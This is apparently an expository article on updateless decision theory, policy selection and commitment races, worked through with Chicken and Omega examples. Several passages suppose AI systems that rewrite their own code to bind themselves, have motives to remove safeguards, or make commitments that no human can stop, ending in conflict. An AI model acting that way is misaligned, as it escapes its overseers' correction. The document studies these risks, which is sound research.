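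Garrabrant then listed the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The other is that agents can't observe the results of actions they don't take. An agent offered $5 or $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 would lead to disaster, always take the $5, and never find out that it was wrong. Demski suggested in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* that solving this problem might also solve the first. If an agent had a reliable account of what it would have earned under other strategies, it could follow the strategy with the best record, whatever it had since learned. But he later wrote that the problem of finding such an account "seems almost impossible to solve".

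### Choosing a policy early and thinking for longer

Demski then described a way around the problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy. The inductor keeps running, and the policy determines how the agent acts on the later, better beliefs.

Let Pₙ be the inductor's beliefs after n steps, and let f(n) be much smaller than n. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility according to the early beliefs P_f(n). It then waits until step n and takes the action π(Pₙ). A policy is a program that receives all the later beliefs, so it can use some of them and disregard others.

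In Omega's bet, the agent pays if the digit takes more than f(n) steps to compute. When it chooses its policy, it still thinks even and odd are equally likely, so paying looks $450 better than refusing. The policy might also include giving the correct parity in any quiz.

The method also solves Agent Simulates Predictor, in which an agent lost $1 million because it could work out the forecast. In Demski's version, the predictor has less computing time than the agent, but enough to repeat the short calculation that selects the agent's policy. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast when it selects its policy, so it can see that the forecast will depend on that policy, and it chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5 percent of the time.

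Choosing a policy early doesn't always mean paying. In XOR blackmail, there is a 1 percent chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $10,000. Omega sends a letter asking for $100 only if either you have termites or you will pay, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying would mean you have no termites, which makes it look worthwhile. But someone who always pays loses $199 on average, while someone who never pays loses $100, because paying has no effect on termites. An agent using policy selection takes this into account before any letter arrives, so it doesn't pay.

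Policy selection resembles an earlier proposal, UDT 2. When the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how they differed, Demski replied that policy selection, unlike UDT 2, has a precise definition. UDT 2 would also be completely updateless, while policy selection is "mostly updateless", to a degree that depends on f. He didn't expect to find a problem that policy selection gets right and UDT 2 gets wrong.

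Policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent sometimes takes an action only to learn what happens, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses for this reason. An agent that starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous will cross only to learn what happens, so its experience will seem to confirm the danger. Demski also sketched a proof that even an agent that starts out optimistic will eventually convince itself, by reasoning about its own proofs, that it shouldn't cross. Making f grow more slowly only delays this. Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly.

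### When to choose

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, its beliefs are still chaotic. If it chooses too late, it may already have learned something it needed to disregard. With a smaller f, the agent can accept Omega's bet on digits that are easier to compute, but it must rely on cruder beliefs about everything else.

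In Chicken, if Alice chooses after a moment's thought, she may not yet understand how bad a crash would be, or may assign an absurd probability to Bob being able to predict her. If she thinks for an hour, she will understand all this, but she may also have worked out that Bob will dare. There may be a good time to choose in between, but nothing guarantees it. Alice learns facts in the order she can compute them, and if Bob's program is the single instruction "dare", she may understand that program before anything else.

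Another of Demski's examples shows that an agent can learn a fact too early for any choice of f to help. Someone designs an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent dislikes planting but prefers it to not existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But if its designer gave it sense data, or axioms about itself, from the first step, it already knows that it exists and has no reason to plant.

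Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked in the comments why the agent couldn't repeat the trick and use still earlier beliefs to decide how to choose the policy. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried adding such levels. Each one gives more protection against harmful information but leaves the first decision to a more ignorant version of the agent. He called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable" because an agent that knows exactly what it should update on has either thought about it for a long time, and so has already updated, or been lucky with its prior.

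Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the beginning and deciding then what to do about each. Demski answered that the earliest beliefs aren't good enough for recognizing one. He preferred to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless might give up control to beings that we don't think exist, and one too updateful might miss chances to cooperate.

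It is also unclear how two such agents would treat each other. Demski thought a plausible policy for the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than one expects from the other player. If both players do this, each raises its probability in response to the other's, and they move toward full cooperation. The policy isn't an equilibrium, though, because a player whose opponent follows it gains by cooperating slightly less. Demski expected the outcome to change dramatically if the two agents chose their policies after different amounts of thought.

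### Eight ways to be partly updateless

In 2024 Soto described a richer set of options than the function f, which makes updatelessness look like a matter of degree. In his terms, an agent updates on a fact if some of its actions would have been different had the fact been different. An agent can therefore know a fact without updating on it, and an updateless agent can plan to update on a fact if its prior favors doing so. He treats a commitment as a list of facts the agent won't update on.

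Suppose Alice could learn three facts: the parity of the digit (p), what Bob's program will do (q), and which of two roads home is shorter (r). She then has eight possible commitments.

| Number of facts she ignores | Possible commitments |
|---|---|
| None | Use all three facts |
| One | Ignore p; ignore q; ignore r |
| Two | Ignore p and q; ignore p and r; ignore q and r |
| Three | Ignore all three facts |

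These commitments form a lattice. Ignoring both p and q is more updateless than ignoring only p, but ignoring only p can't be ranked against ignoring only q. If Alice ignores only p, she takes Omega's bet but gives way to a daring Bob, whereas if she ignores only q, she stands up to Bob but loses the bet. If Bob is a predictor, she would probably want to ignore p and q and use r, but if he is simply reckless, ignoring q leads to a crash.

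Each additional fact doubles the number of possible commitments, so 20 facts allow more than a million. A commenter noted that an agent could also make finer commitments, such as ignoring a fact with some probability or updating only if at least three of five facts turn out to be true.

A real agent can't choose from a complete list, because it has never thought of most of the facts it might learn. It has to commit to a rule for sorting them without knowing how the rule will sort everything. Soto's simplest example is a rule that rejects any information containing the word "dare". Alice can predict what this rule will do, but it will miss a lot of harmful information. At the other extreme, she could have a copy of herself examine each fact and decide whether to pass it on. The copy would have better judgment, but she can't easily predict its decisions, and it might react to a harmful fact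 even if it didn't pass it on.

Studying a rule also gives Alice information, because she has to think about Bob to find out how the rule treats facts about him. And facts are connected, so she may be unable to ignore one while using others. If she knows that Bob wants to win and expects her to give way, she can infer that he will dare, even if her rule keeps her from reading his program. The truth of some statements also becomes obvious as soon as she first considers them.

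At each step the agent therefore has to decide whether to study its options further or commit to one of them. Soto doubted that refining this scheme would help anyone choose. He thought the useful work was to judge which particular kinds of information are safe to learn.

### Updating on reasoning but not on observations

One of Soto's readers proposed a simpler rule: be updateless about observations, but update freely on computations. An agent that followed this rule would never have reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would pay Omega after a coin toss and cooperate in the prediction problems that actually come up. It would lose Omega's bet on the digit of pi, but the reader thought such bets were rare. The reader also thought that an agent that saw one coming could commit in advance, perhaps by building another agent to handle it.

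Soto made two objections. The first draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no sharp line between truths of logic and truths about the world. For example, if Alice works out a digit in her head, that is a computation, but if she reads it off a calculator, it seems to be an observation. Similarly, she can either calculate Bob's move or see it. Soto allowed that this might not matter in practice if all the relevant agents drew the line in the same place.

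The reader didn't see a problem, because a designer who specifies a prior over possible worlds and a channel for observations can build an agent that updates on its internal calculations but not on what comes through the channel. Different agents could draw the line differently and discuss the unclear cases. Another commenter defended the distinction by arguing that an agent with unlimited computing power would have no logical uncertainty left but would still need to look at the coin.

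This seems a good answer to whether such an agent is possible, but the agent acts differently depending on how it learned a fact. Alice drives on if she sees Bob dare but swerves if she calculates that he will, so Bob would want to make his choice easy for her to calculate.

Soto's second objection was that other agents might not follow the rule. If he were sure that everyone else would give up the advantages of being updateless about logic, he would too. But he expected agents to start with different priors, and some might commit early to exploiting those who update on their own reasoning.

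Soto agreed Omega's exact bet would be rare, but thought equivalent situations might be common in bargaining. He also doubted that building another agent would get around the problem, because the agent would have to make this commitment before it had thought much, and might commit to something foolish.

The reader asked why it would matter if some agents were updateless about logic. To the reader, Soto's discussion of bargaining seemed to show this leading to terrible decisions, so the reader wanted a bargaining example where it was useful. Soto left the question for a later conversation. The reader accepted that the rule would sometimes lose value, but preferred this to "the mess that comes from being updateless-on-logic".

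In Agent Simulates Predictor, and in the case of a human who refuses to swerve for a much cleverer machine, an agent that updates on its own calculations does worse because its opponent knows it will update. The proposal to update on one's calculations is best for someone who expects few such opponents, or who worries more about making a foolish commitment than about being exploited.

Soto and Demski built a model in which agents use logical inductors to learn logical facts over time, hoping to keep the benefits of both learning and commitment. Soto reports that the work ended without a rule for exactly what agents should update on. This remained a free parameter, which the designer or the agent's prior has to supply.

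### Diffractor's search for a workable algorithm

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) instead looked for kinds of environments in which an updateless agent could do well. Diffractor began the series in March 2024 and planned ten parts, with an algorithm in the eighth. By December 2025, the index listed five parts.

The first part, *UDT1.01*, shows how hard it is to compare complete policies, as UDT 1.1 requires. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each step and then takes one of two actions. It has 128 possible policies for three steps, about 2 billion for five, and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. For any policy, there could also be an environment that rewards the agent only if it follows that policy in every conceivable situation. No method can do well in all such environments, so Diffractor argues that progress depends on ruling some of them out.

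Diffractor mainly considers environments in which the effect of an action in one situation doesn't depend on what the agent would do in others. Such environments are much easier to describe, and they make it possible to measure how much an action in one situation affects what happens in another. An agent can then ask whether its present choice matters mostly for its present situation or mostly because something predicted it earlier. If the influence through predictions is limited, the plans the agent made earliest, when it knew least, can't determine everything it does later.

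The series also discusses when an agent should wait before choosing. Suppose Alice thinks Bob has a 1 in 10 chance of daring. If she has to choose now, she swerves and expects −0.55. If she can first work out what he will do, she will dare if he swerves and swerve if he dares, so she expects −0.1. Diffractor argues that logical inductors will come to prefer waiting for this reason, as long as choosing an action now is never worth more than the agent's later self will estimate that action to be worth.

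That condition fails if Bob can see commitments that Alice makes now but isn't clever enough to foresee what she will decide later. He swerves if she commits now to daring, but nothing she decides later can influence him. The condition also fails if Alice expects her later estimates to be predictably wrong.

UDT 1.01 combines the beliefs the agent holds at different times. The agent uses its current beliefs to estimate how an action will affect the future. An action can also affect the past if something predicted it, and the agent estimates those effects using the beliefs of the past self who was affected. It estimates effects on courses of events that didn't happen using the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which course would happen. A final term corrects for cases where an early commitment can achieve something that a later decision can't.

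In Omega's bet, the agent would therefore judge its chance of the prize by what it believed just before computing the digit. It would normally pay, but it could keep the $100 if it had since discovered a far more important use for the money than its past self had imagined.

Diffractor found that, under strong assumptions, shifting an agent's behavior slightly toward UDT 1.01 helps at least as much as shifting it toward any other method. But a logical inductor couldn't simply supply the beliefs this requires. According to Soto, Diffractor also has unpublished results showing that updateless policies are not so hard to compute and do well in the long run, assuming that little information is harmful to learn.

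That assumption is reasonable for an agent that mostly deals with weather or engineering, where knowing more rarely hurts. But when the agent faces opponents who can predict what it will learn and how it will react, the assumption leaves out much of the original problem.

### Wyeth's case for updating first

Cole Wyeth criticized existing versions of UDT in two essays in 2025. In the first, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he asks how far back an updateless agent should go to find its prior. If it keeps every commitment it would have wanted to make at the earliest possible time, it may have to rely on beliefs from before it knew anything about the universe. If it is updateless about logic too, it could follow a bad strategy forever "simply because it at one point was wrong about math".

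Suppose Omega bases its bet on whether a random 44-digit number is prime, paying $1,000 if it is and asking for $100 if it isn't. Only about 1 in 100 such numbers is prime, so a policy of paying loses about $89 per bet. But if the agent's earliest beliefs put the chance at one-half, with no room for correction, it will value the policy at $450 per bet and keep paying even after it has learned that such primes are rare.

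Wyeth's alternative is an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it knows to decide what commitments to make. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT". It should do well in prediction problems it anticipates, and it can learn some mathematics before it commits. But if it can rewrite itself from the moment it starts running, it may also commit while it knows almost nothing. Wyeth concedes that this isn't a clean theory, since it doesn't specify what the agent will eventually turn itself into. He also accepts that UDT might work with a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed.

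The second essay, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, presents an objection that doesn't depend on logical uncertainty. Suppose Omega tosses a coin, offers you $10 on tails, and pays you $1,000 on heads only if you would have turned down the $10. Before the toss, planning to turn it down has an expected value of $500, and planning to take it has an expected value of $5. But suppose the coin has already landed tails, and you are building an AI to collect money for you. If its prior still gives heads a probability of one-half, it will turn down the $10 to win $1,000 in a world you know doesn't exist. Wyeth calls such losses a tax, and asks what happens if Omega keeps asking for more money based on the same toss.

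Wyeth is answering an argument about tiling. A property of an agent tiles if the agent preserves it when it modifies itself or builds successors. Demski and colleagues study tiling because a safeguard is of little use if an AI system has a motive to remove it. The argument is that an agent with another decision theory would want to make itself updateless, so it seems simpler to build it that way. Wyeth replies that such an agent would want to stop updating only from then on, with no reason to discard what it had already learned. He thinks designers should build agents that keep updating at least until the agents know more than their designers. Until then, designers could prevent the agents from modifying themselves, or give them priors that make them cautious about it.

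Wyeth thinks humans have lost almost nothing by not being updateless, because real life contains "essentially no Newcomb-like problems". Soto, by contrast, thinks bargaining is full of them. A commenter on the second essay added that updating doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, because an agent that has learned a great deal still has to work out how its choices affect others who are reasoning about it.

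Wyeth recommends that people who want to be updateless anyway use a recent set of beliefs as their prior, perhaps everything they know now. They then avoid giving up value for the sake of worlds they have already ruled out. But they also have to accept every commitment they already know others have made. If Alice adopts the policy today and knows that Bob threw out his steering wheel yesterday, she will swerve.

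## Commitment races and the case that the trade-off is unavoidable, 2019 to 2024

Alice gives way in that last case because she learned of Bob's commitment before she chose her own policy. She could have avoided this by choosing sooner, when she knew less. But Bob can reason the same way, so each has a reason to decide before learning what the other has decided.

### Two agents that both want to decide first

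In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that an updateless agent always wants the option of moving first. The agent expects this option to do no harm, since it can use an early move to postpone its decision. It wants to fix its policy before anyone else does, so that the others have to respond to it. But it also wants to know how they would respond to each policy it might choose, because otherwise it can't tell which is best.

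Alice can't have both if Bob is the same kind of agent. To find out how he would respond to her, she has to think about him, and she may then learn what he is going to do, even though she wanted to decide without knowing that. Bob has the same problem with her. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

The decision also gets harder as they try to make it earlier. Alice has two actions in Chicken and, if she can see Bob's move, four policies. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to choose one of her four policies in response to each of his four. If she wants to choose one of those 256 in response to each of Bob's 256, the number of options has 617 digits. Yet she has to choose faster, and by simpler reasoning, so that Bob can foresee the result. Demski concludes that people choosing policies early face the same coordination problem as people choosing actions late, but with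 more options and less time to think.

Demski compares updateless agents to players who write their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's. Players who move at the same time always face this problem to some extent, but ordinary players can use past experience to guess which equilibrium the others are aiming for. Demski says an updateless agent can't do this. That seems a little too strong, because an updateless agent can adopt a policy of following whatever custom it observes. But it has to choose that policy without knowing what the custom is or whether Bob will take advantage of those who follow it.

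The numbered copies that Dai used to motivate UDT 1.1 could coordinate because they had the same prior and broke ties in the same way. Nothing guarantees this for Alice and Bob. Some moral philosophers ask what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Demski worries that each updateless agent is behind its own veil. People mostly share beliefs because they have learned similar things from living in the same world, so a veil that hides what they have learned also hides the beliefs they share.

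Demski still thought agents should be updateless about things like coin tosses. He suggested they might learn from experience which updateless point of view to adopt, which would make their veils more likely to match. He didn't know whether this would help them coordinate.

### Which agent is first

An agent can decide before its opponent and still be the follower. Suppose Alice works out today, before settling on a policy, that Bob will throw out his steering wheel next year. If she decides to give way because of this, she is responding to his commitment even though he hasn't made it yet.

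*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) introduced logical time to describe this kind of order. Suppose you are playing chess and consider moving your bishop. You play out the rest of the game in your head, see that you would lose, and make a different move. Your actual move depends on the imagined game, so it comes later in logical time. Similarly, an agent that predicts another agent's decision comes after that decision. Two agents that try to predict each other are each trying to be later, but in Chicken it can be better to be earlier.

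An agent can also learn about its situation by examining simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Demski argues that this makes every game a repeated game in logical time. An agent could then play tit for tat even in a prisoner's dilemma that happens only once, by responding to what its opponent does in the simpler versions. But repeated games have very many equilibria, many of them bad for everyone, so the players still wouldn't know which one to expect.

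Demski meant logical time as an informal aid and discouraged attempts to define it. One simple model orders facts by how long they take to prove. The order then depends on the axioms, because stronger axioms can allow a short proof of something that would otherwise need a long one. This is how the agent and the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor can each seem to come after the other. A commenter asked when agents would have reason to use compatible versions of logical time. The answer could matter a great deal in Chicken, because if Alice believes she comes first and Bob believes he does, both will dare.

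### Kokotajlo's commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He worried mainly about agents he calls consequentialists, in the narrow sense that they choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care about history, such as whether someone maliciously arranged the options they now face.

Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards because they threaten others whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them. A child who thought only about consequences, for example, wouldn't hand over his lunch money if that would invite more bullying. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

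An agent like this has a strong incentive to become updateless, which Kokotajlo compared to making many commitments at once. He thought this incentive would be especially strong among agents that bargain by predicting one another without communicating. Such agents can't bluff, because the others can work out what they are thinking, so they may want to commit before they think further.

In one of his examples, two AI systems think briefly about all this and rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Many years later they meet and end up at war because they define bullying differently. One counts any demand that exceeds the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gotten.

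The two systems might be fighting over very little. Suppose they are dividing a resource, and the first system's utility equals its share, while the second's equals the square root of its share. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two utilities, gives the first system 66.7 percent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 61.8 percent and the second 38.2 percent. If the first insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands total 104.9 percent, so they are in dispute over about 5 percent of the resource.

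*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adopts Kokotajlo's term and adds that people might hand such decisions to machines because an AI agent's commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. If two of these commitments clash, nobody can stop them.

### Chicken one level up

Waiting to find out whether the other driver has committed can have the same payoffs as swerving.

Suppose Alice and Bob each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to commit to daring or to wait. A driver who waits sees whether the other has committed and gives way if so. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who gives way, so each gets 0 or −1 with equal probability, an average of −0.5.

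| | Bob waits | Bob commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice commits** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is the original table for Chicken with new labels. If Alice thinks Bob will commit with probability p, she expects −10p from committing and −p − 0.5(1 − p) from waiting. Committing is better if p is below 1/19, or about 5.3 percent. If she puts p at 2 percent, she expects −0.2 from committing and −0.51 from waiting, so she commits. If Bob also puts the chance that she will commit at 2 percent, he commits too, and both get −10.

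Both drivers calculated correctly, and 2 percent might be a good estimate for drivers in general. But anyone who holds this estimate will commit, so the estimate is badly wrong when two such drivers meet. The clash here comes from overly optimistic priors, whereas the economic models of mutual commitment produced clashes even between players with correct beliefs about each other.

A worse crash makes the drivers more careful but doesn't remove the problem. If a crash gave each driver −100, committing would be better only if p were below about 0.5 percent, but two drivers who put p at 0.2 percent would still both commit.

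Adding another stage doesn't help either. Alice and Bob could each either decide immediately to commit or first check whether the other has done so. If a driver who checks gives way to one who decided immediately, and two drivers who both check toss a coin, the payoffs are the same again.

The calculation assumes that Bob's decision is independent of Alice's. If they reason alike, she may take her own decision to commit as evidence that he is committing too. Suppose there is a chance c that his choice will match hers for this reason, and that otherwise he commits 2 percent of the time. Waiting is then better for her if c is above about 3.2 percent. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay raised a related idea from a 2009 discussion, that an agent deciding to think less may have to expect its opponents to decide the same. The commenter thought this could be a way out of the race, but awkward to rely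 on when deciding how long an AI should think before it commits. This reasoning also doesn't help an agent that follows causal decision theory, or one that considers its opponent too different from itself for its own decision to be useful evidence about the opponent's.

### Would capable agents really do this?

Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents who saw the danger might commit badly, because they would have to choose before they had finished working out which commitments were better. They would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the risk that another agent would commit first, and this risk would push them to commit earlier than was good for them as a group.

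For example, suppose that an hour's thought would tell Alice whether Bob had committed, and that she could still safely commit afterward if he hadn't. If she thinks first, she gets −1 if he has committed by the end of the hour and 0 otherwise. If she commits at once and there is a 2 percent chance that he has already committed, her expected payoff is −0.2. So she should think first only if the chance that he will have committed by the end of the hour is below 20 percent. That chance may be much higher if Bob makes the same calculation about her and decides to hurry.

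Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system might bind itself by changing its own code, and might find it easier than people do to make its commitments credible. Some systems might also be too powerful for others to retaliate against, or might care less about reputation than people do. And humans do fight, especially where no government restrains them.

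Another possible objection is that an AI gullible enough to commit in a hurry would fall for any argument for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but didn't want to count on it.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that Bob can defeat Alice's commitment by wearing a blindfold. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because the driver must then act on his prior and may hope that the other driver sees the blindfold and adapts to it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they still have to play Chicken, but without seeing each other.

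Another reader thought UDT made early commitments unnecessary. When a threat arrives, Alice can ask what she would have committed to beforehand if she had been as intelligent as she is now. She gets the benefit of an early commitment without having to make one while ignorant.

Kokotajlo had trouble with the phrase "as intelligent as she is now". Her present intelligence includes things she has learned, such as who makes threats and how often. If she keeps too much of this knowledge when she imagines her earlier self, she may conclude that she would have planned to give in to threats, and others can then bully her. If she removes too much, her imagined self may make foolish commitments. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to it.

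Kokotajlo described the essay's claims as vaguely stated and weakly held when he published it. By September 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. Yudkowsky argued that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races, because sensible ones would sometimes refuse unfair demands. Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, was less sure that a good solution existed even in theory.

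### Learning everything and then choosing what to use

Some people hoped that superintelligent agents would avoid these conflicts simply by being updateless. Soto (2024) replied in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this hope overlooks a basic trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of not reacting to what one learns.

Alice faces this trade-off even if she never sees Bob's move. Thinking about what he might do is a crude simulation of him, and she can learn something about his likely choice from even a little general reasoning about the incentives in Chicken. Soto argues that functional decision theory doesn't free her from the trade-off, because it needs a prior about how her decision affects other agents. If that prior favors committing without further thought, she may join the race like any other agent.

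Soto argues that Alice can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, even though nobody can force her to use a fact she knows. If her decision about which facts to use depends on what they are, Bob can influence her through that decision. If it doesn't, she has chosen what to ignore without using what she learned, as an updateless agent does.

Suppose Alice examines everything she learns about Bob and plans to ignore whatever would weaken her position. She discovers that he has committed to daring. If she ignores this, she crashes. If she makes an exception because a crash would be too bad, she gives way, and if Bob foresaw the exception, he had good reason to commit. She examined the facts to protect herself, but doing so has made her a follower.

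This part of the argument is hard to dispute. Let x be what Alice could learn, g(x) the part she decides to use, and h the rule by which she acts on that part. Her action is h(g(x)), so the two steps together are just another policy for responding to x. A more elaborate way of selecting information can give her a better policy, but it can't make her action both respond to a fact and stay independent of it.

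Showing that Alice must lose something requires further premises. Other agents must predict, better than chance, how her action will depend on what she learns, and they must act on that prediction. There must also be information she would want to use in some situations but not others, and she must be unable to distinguish these situations in advance. If she can distinguish them, as with the quiz question about a digit of pi, she can write an exception into her policy and keep both benefits.

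Making a choice depend on another agent's move isn't always harmful. Against a perfect predictor, Alice did better by copying his move than by best-responding to it, because copying doesn't reward him for daring.

In Chicken, one can prove a limited version of Soto's claim. Suppose Bob is either a perfect predictor or a reckless driver who always dares, and Alice can't tell which. The best she can get is 0 against the predictor and −1 against the reckless driver. To get 0 against the predictor, she must be willing to dare when he dares, but then she gets −10 against the reckless driver. So no policy is best against both, and her choice has to depend on how likely she thinks each is.

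Soto doesn't prove this for every agent and environment. He thinks that he and others have found good reasons to believe the problem is a basic feature of combining learning with game theory, and he counts their failure to solve it as only weak additional evidence. He also allows that some kinds of information may usually be safe to learn, and that superintelligent agents might notice this before getting stuck in a race. When a commenter suggested that the problem came from multiplayer games rather than from updatelessness, Soto agreed that it came from how agents interact, at least as researchers model those interactions. He added that practical solutions suited to our circumstances might almost eliminate the problem, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic.

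### Committing before looking

A later essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence), questions whether agents need to hurry to commit. If Alice avoids simulating Bob until she has committed, he can't influence her in the meantime. She can therefore spend a long time choosing a sensible policy, commit to it, and only then look at what he has done.

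The essay's author soon found two difficulties. First, Alice could easily imagine Bob accurately by accident while choosing a policy for dealing with him. Second, she might want to add a clause to her commitment under which she gives way to anyone who committed before realizing that she would include it.

The clause spares Alice some crashes. It also doesn't seem to encourage anyone to commit, because it excludes everyone who committed in the hope of benefiting from it, so she appears to have no reason to leave it out. But if careful agents all include it, the winners are still those who commit early and thoughtlessly. The author called this a potentially fatal flaw and acknowledged that commitment races might remain a serious problem.

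### Does an updateless agent have to fear information?

In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn things. He wrote that such an agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. In his view, updatelessness therefore stops information from doing harm, and the agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing something.

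Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said he had used the language of fear partly as a caricature. But he replied that the agent must decide beforehand which of its actions may depend on what it learns. No rule for making that decision is right for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors can adopt policies that clash.

The drivers who estimate a 2 percent chance of commitment show how both can be right. Once Alice has committed, she has no reason to avoid finding out that Bob has committed too, because the news doesn't change what she does. She still gets −10, because she chose her policy using a prior that gave this outcome a very low probability.

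Another commenter proposed designing agents so that no information could harm them. Soto thought this was equivalent to making an agent that would never benefit from a further commitment, and that only complete updatelessness could achieve it. Such an agent would have to rely forever on whatever its prior contained, which he considered too risky in a complicated world.

Soto argued that updateless agents can race even though each agent's program already determines what it will do. Thinking only reveals that decision, but the agent doesn't know it in advance. An agent may believe that committing now will make its opponent more likely to give way, while further thinking will make its opponent more likely to notice and become aggressive. That belief gives the agent a reason to stop thinking early, even if its program made stopping inevitable.

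### Agents that nobody can predict

Another objection is that commitment helps an agent only if others can predict its behavior better than chance, and a clever agent may be able to make itself unpredictable. One of Soto's readers imagined a driver who waits until just before the crash and then bases his choice on obscure details of his entire life. An opponent would have to reproduce all those details to predict him. A driver could also use random numbers from a quantum process, which no amount of computing power can predict.

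The same reader pointed out that some agents would profit from being hard to predict. In Omega's bet on a coin toss, an agent that Omega wrongly expected to pay would gain $500 on average, $50 more than one that pays. Such an agent therefore has a reason to hide its intentions, and Omega has a reason to put more resources into predicting it.

If other agents cannot predict an agent's policy, they cannot adapt to it, so the agent gains nothing by committing and cannot be the leader.

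Randomizing may also conceal less than Alice expects. If Bob knows that she dares one time in five, he can't tell what she will do this time, but he will still swerve, because that is his best response whenever the probability that she dares is above 1/19. To be fully unpredictable, she must hide the odds as well. The reader thought she could do this with a procedure that takes little compute to run once but whose odds take a great deal of compute to calculate. Bob would then have to rely on his prior about drivers like Alice. She would have no reason to rush to commit before him, since he couldn't foresee her commitment, but they could still crash.

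## Priors about opponents and possibilities left out, 2023 to 2026

A driver who can't predict her opponent has to rely on her prior about drivers like him. Alice needs a prior even if Bob can read her policy perfectly, because she may not know that he can read it or whether he will respond sensibly.

### How likely is a driver who never gives way?

Macé and colleagues add a second type of driver to their model of Chicken. Bob may be "normal", their term for the usual perfect predictor, or "crazy", meaning that he dares regardless of Alice's policy. Alice can't tell in advance which he is, and she assigns the crazy type a prior probability of p.

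Only two policies are worth considering. Alice dares under both if Bob swerves, and they differ in what she does if he dares.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Give way if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A policy of always daring is better than giving way only if p is below 1/10. Daring is worth −0.2 when p is 2 percent and −3 when p is 30 percent. If a crash were worth −100 to each driver instead of −10, the threshold would be 1/100.

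Alice doesn't revise p when she sees Bob's move. Suppose p is 5 percent, so she adopts the policy of always daring, and Bob dares. This shows that he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have swerved. An updateful driver would now swerve, but an updateless Alice drives on and crashes, because by her prior always daring was worth −0.5 and giving way was worth −1.

Besides reckless drivers, Macé and colleagues include in the crazy type a predictor who dares by mistake or wrongly expects Alice to swerve. They think the most realistic cases come from bargaining, where an opponent may have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. One reader added that a normal driver who managed to commit first would look the same to Alice as a crazy one. Her estimate of p therefore has to include the chance that she has already lost a commitment race.

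Macé and colleagues leave out policies that randomize, which can change the threshold a lot. If a normal Bob can foresee the odds Alice uses but not the result, she can make daring worse for him than swerving by daring only slightly more than one time in ten when he dares. Against a crazy driver she would then average about −1.9 instead of −10, and this policy is better than giving way as long as p is below about 53 percent. But if Bob can also foresee the result, she gains nothing by randomizing, and the threshold stays at 1/10.

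### Possibilities that Alice has never thought of

Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a driver might dare no matter what she does. If she only thought such drivers were rare, she could give them a low probability, but she can't weigh a possibility she hasn't conceived of. Macé and colleagues worry that the hurry of a commitment race makes such gaps in awareness more likely.

A reader suggested that Alice could protect herself a little by reserving some probability for "everything I have thought of is wrong". The reply was that this might make her more cautious about committing, but once she thought of a specific new possibility, she would still need to decide what to do.

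Alice considers only normal predictors, so she plans to dare whatever happens and expects a payoff of 0. Then Bob dares, and her awareness grows to include the possibility that he is a driver who always dares.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and never goes back on an earlier decision, but it will crash into every crazy driver it meets, however common they are. Its plan also stops giving it any guidance if it discovers a rule that forbids the move it had planned.

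An open-minded updateless agent reconsiders its plan, but without updating on everything it has seen. Alice would go through these steps:

1. She lists the possibilities she is now aware of, including crazy drivers.
2. She asks what probabilities she should have given them at the start, before she saw Bob's move.
3. She finds the best policy according to that prior, among those that fit what she has already done.
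4. She follows this policy from then on.

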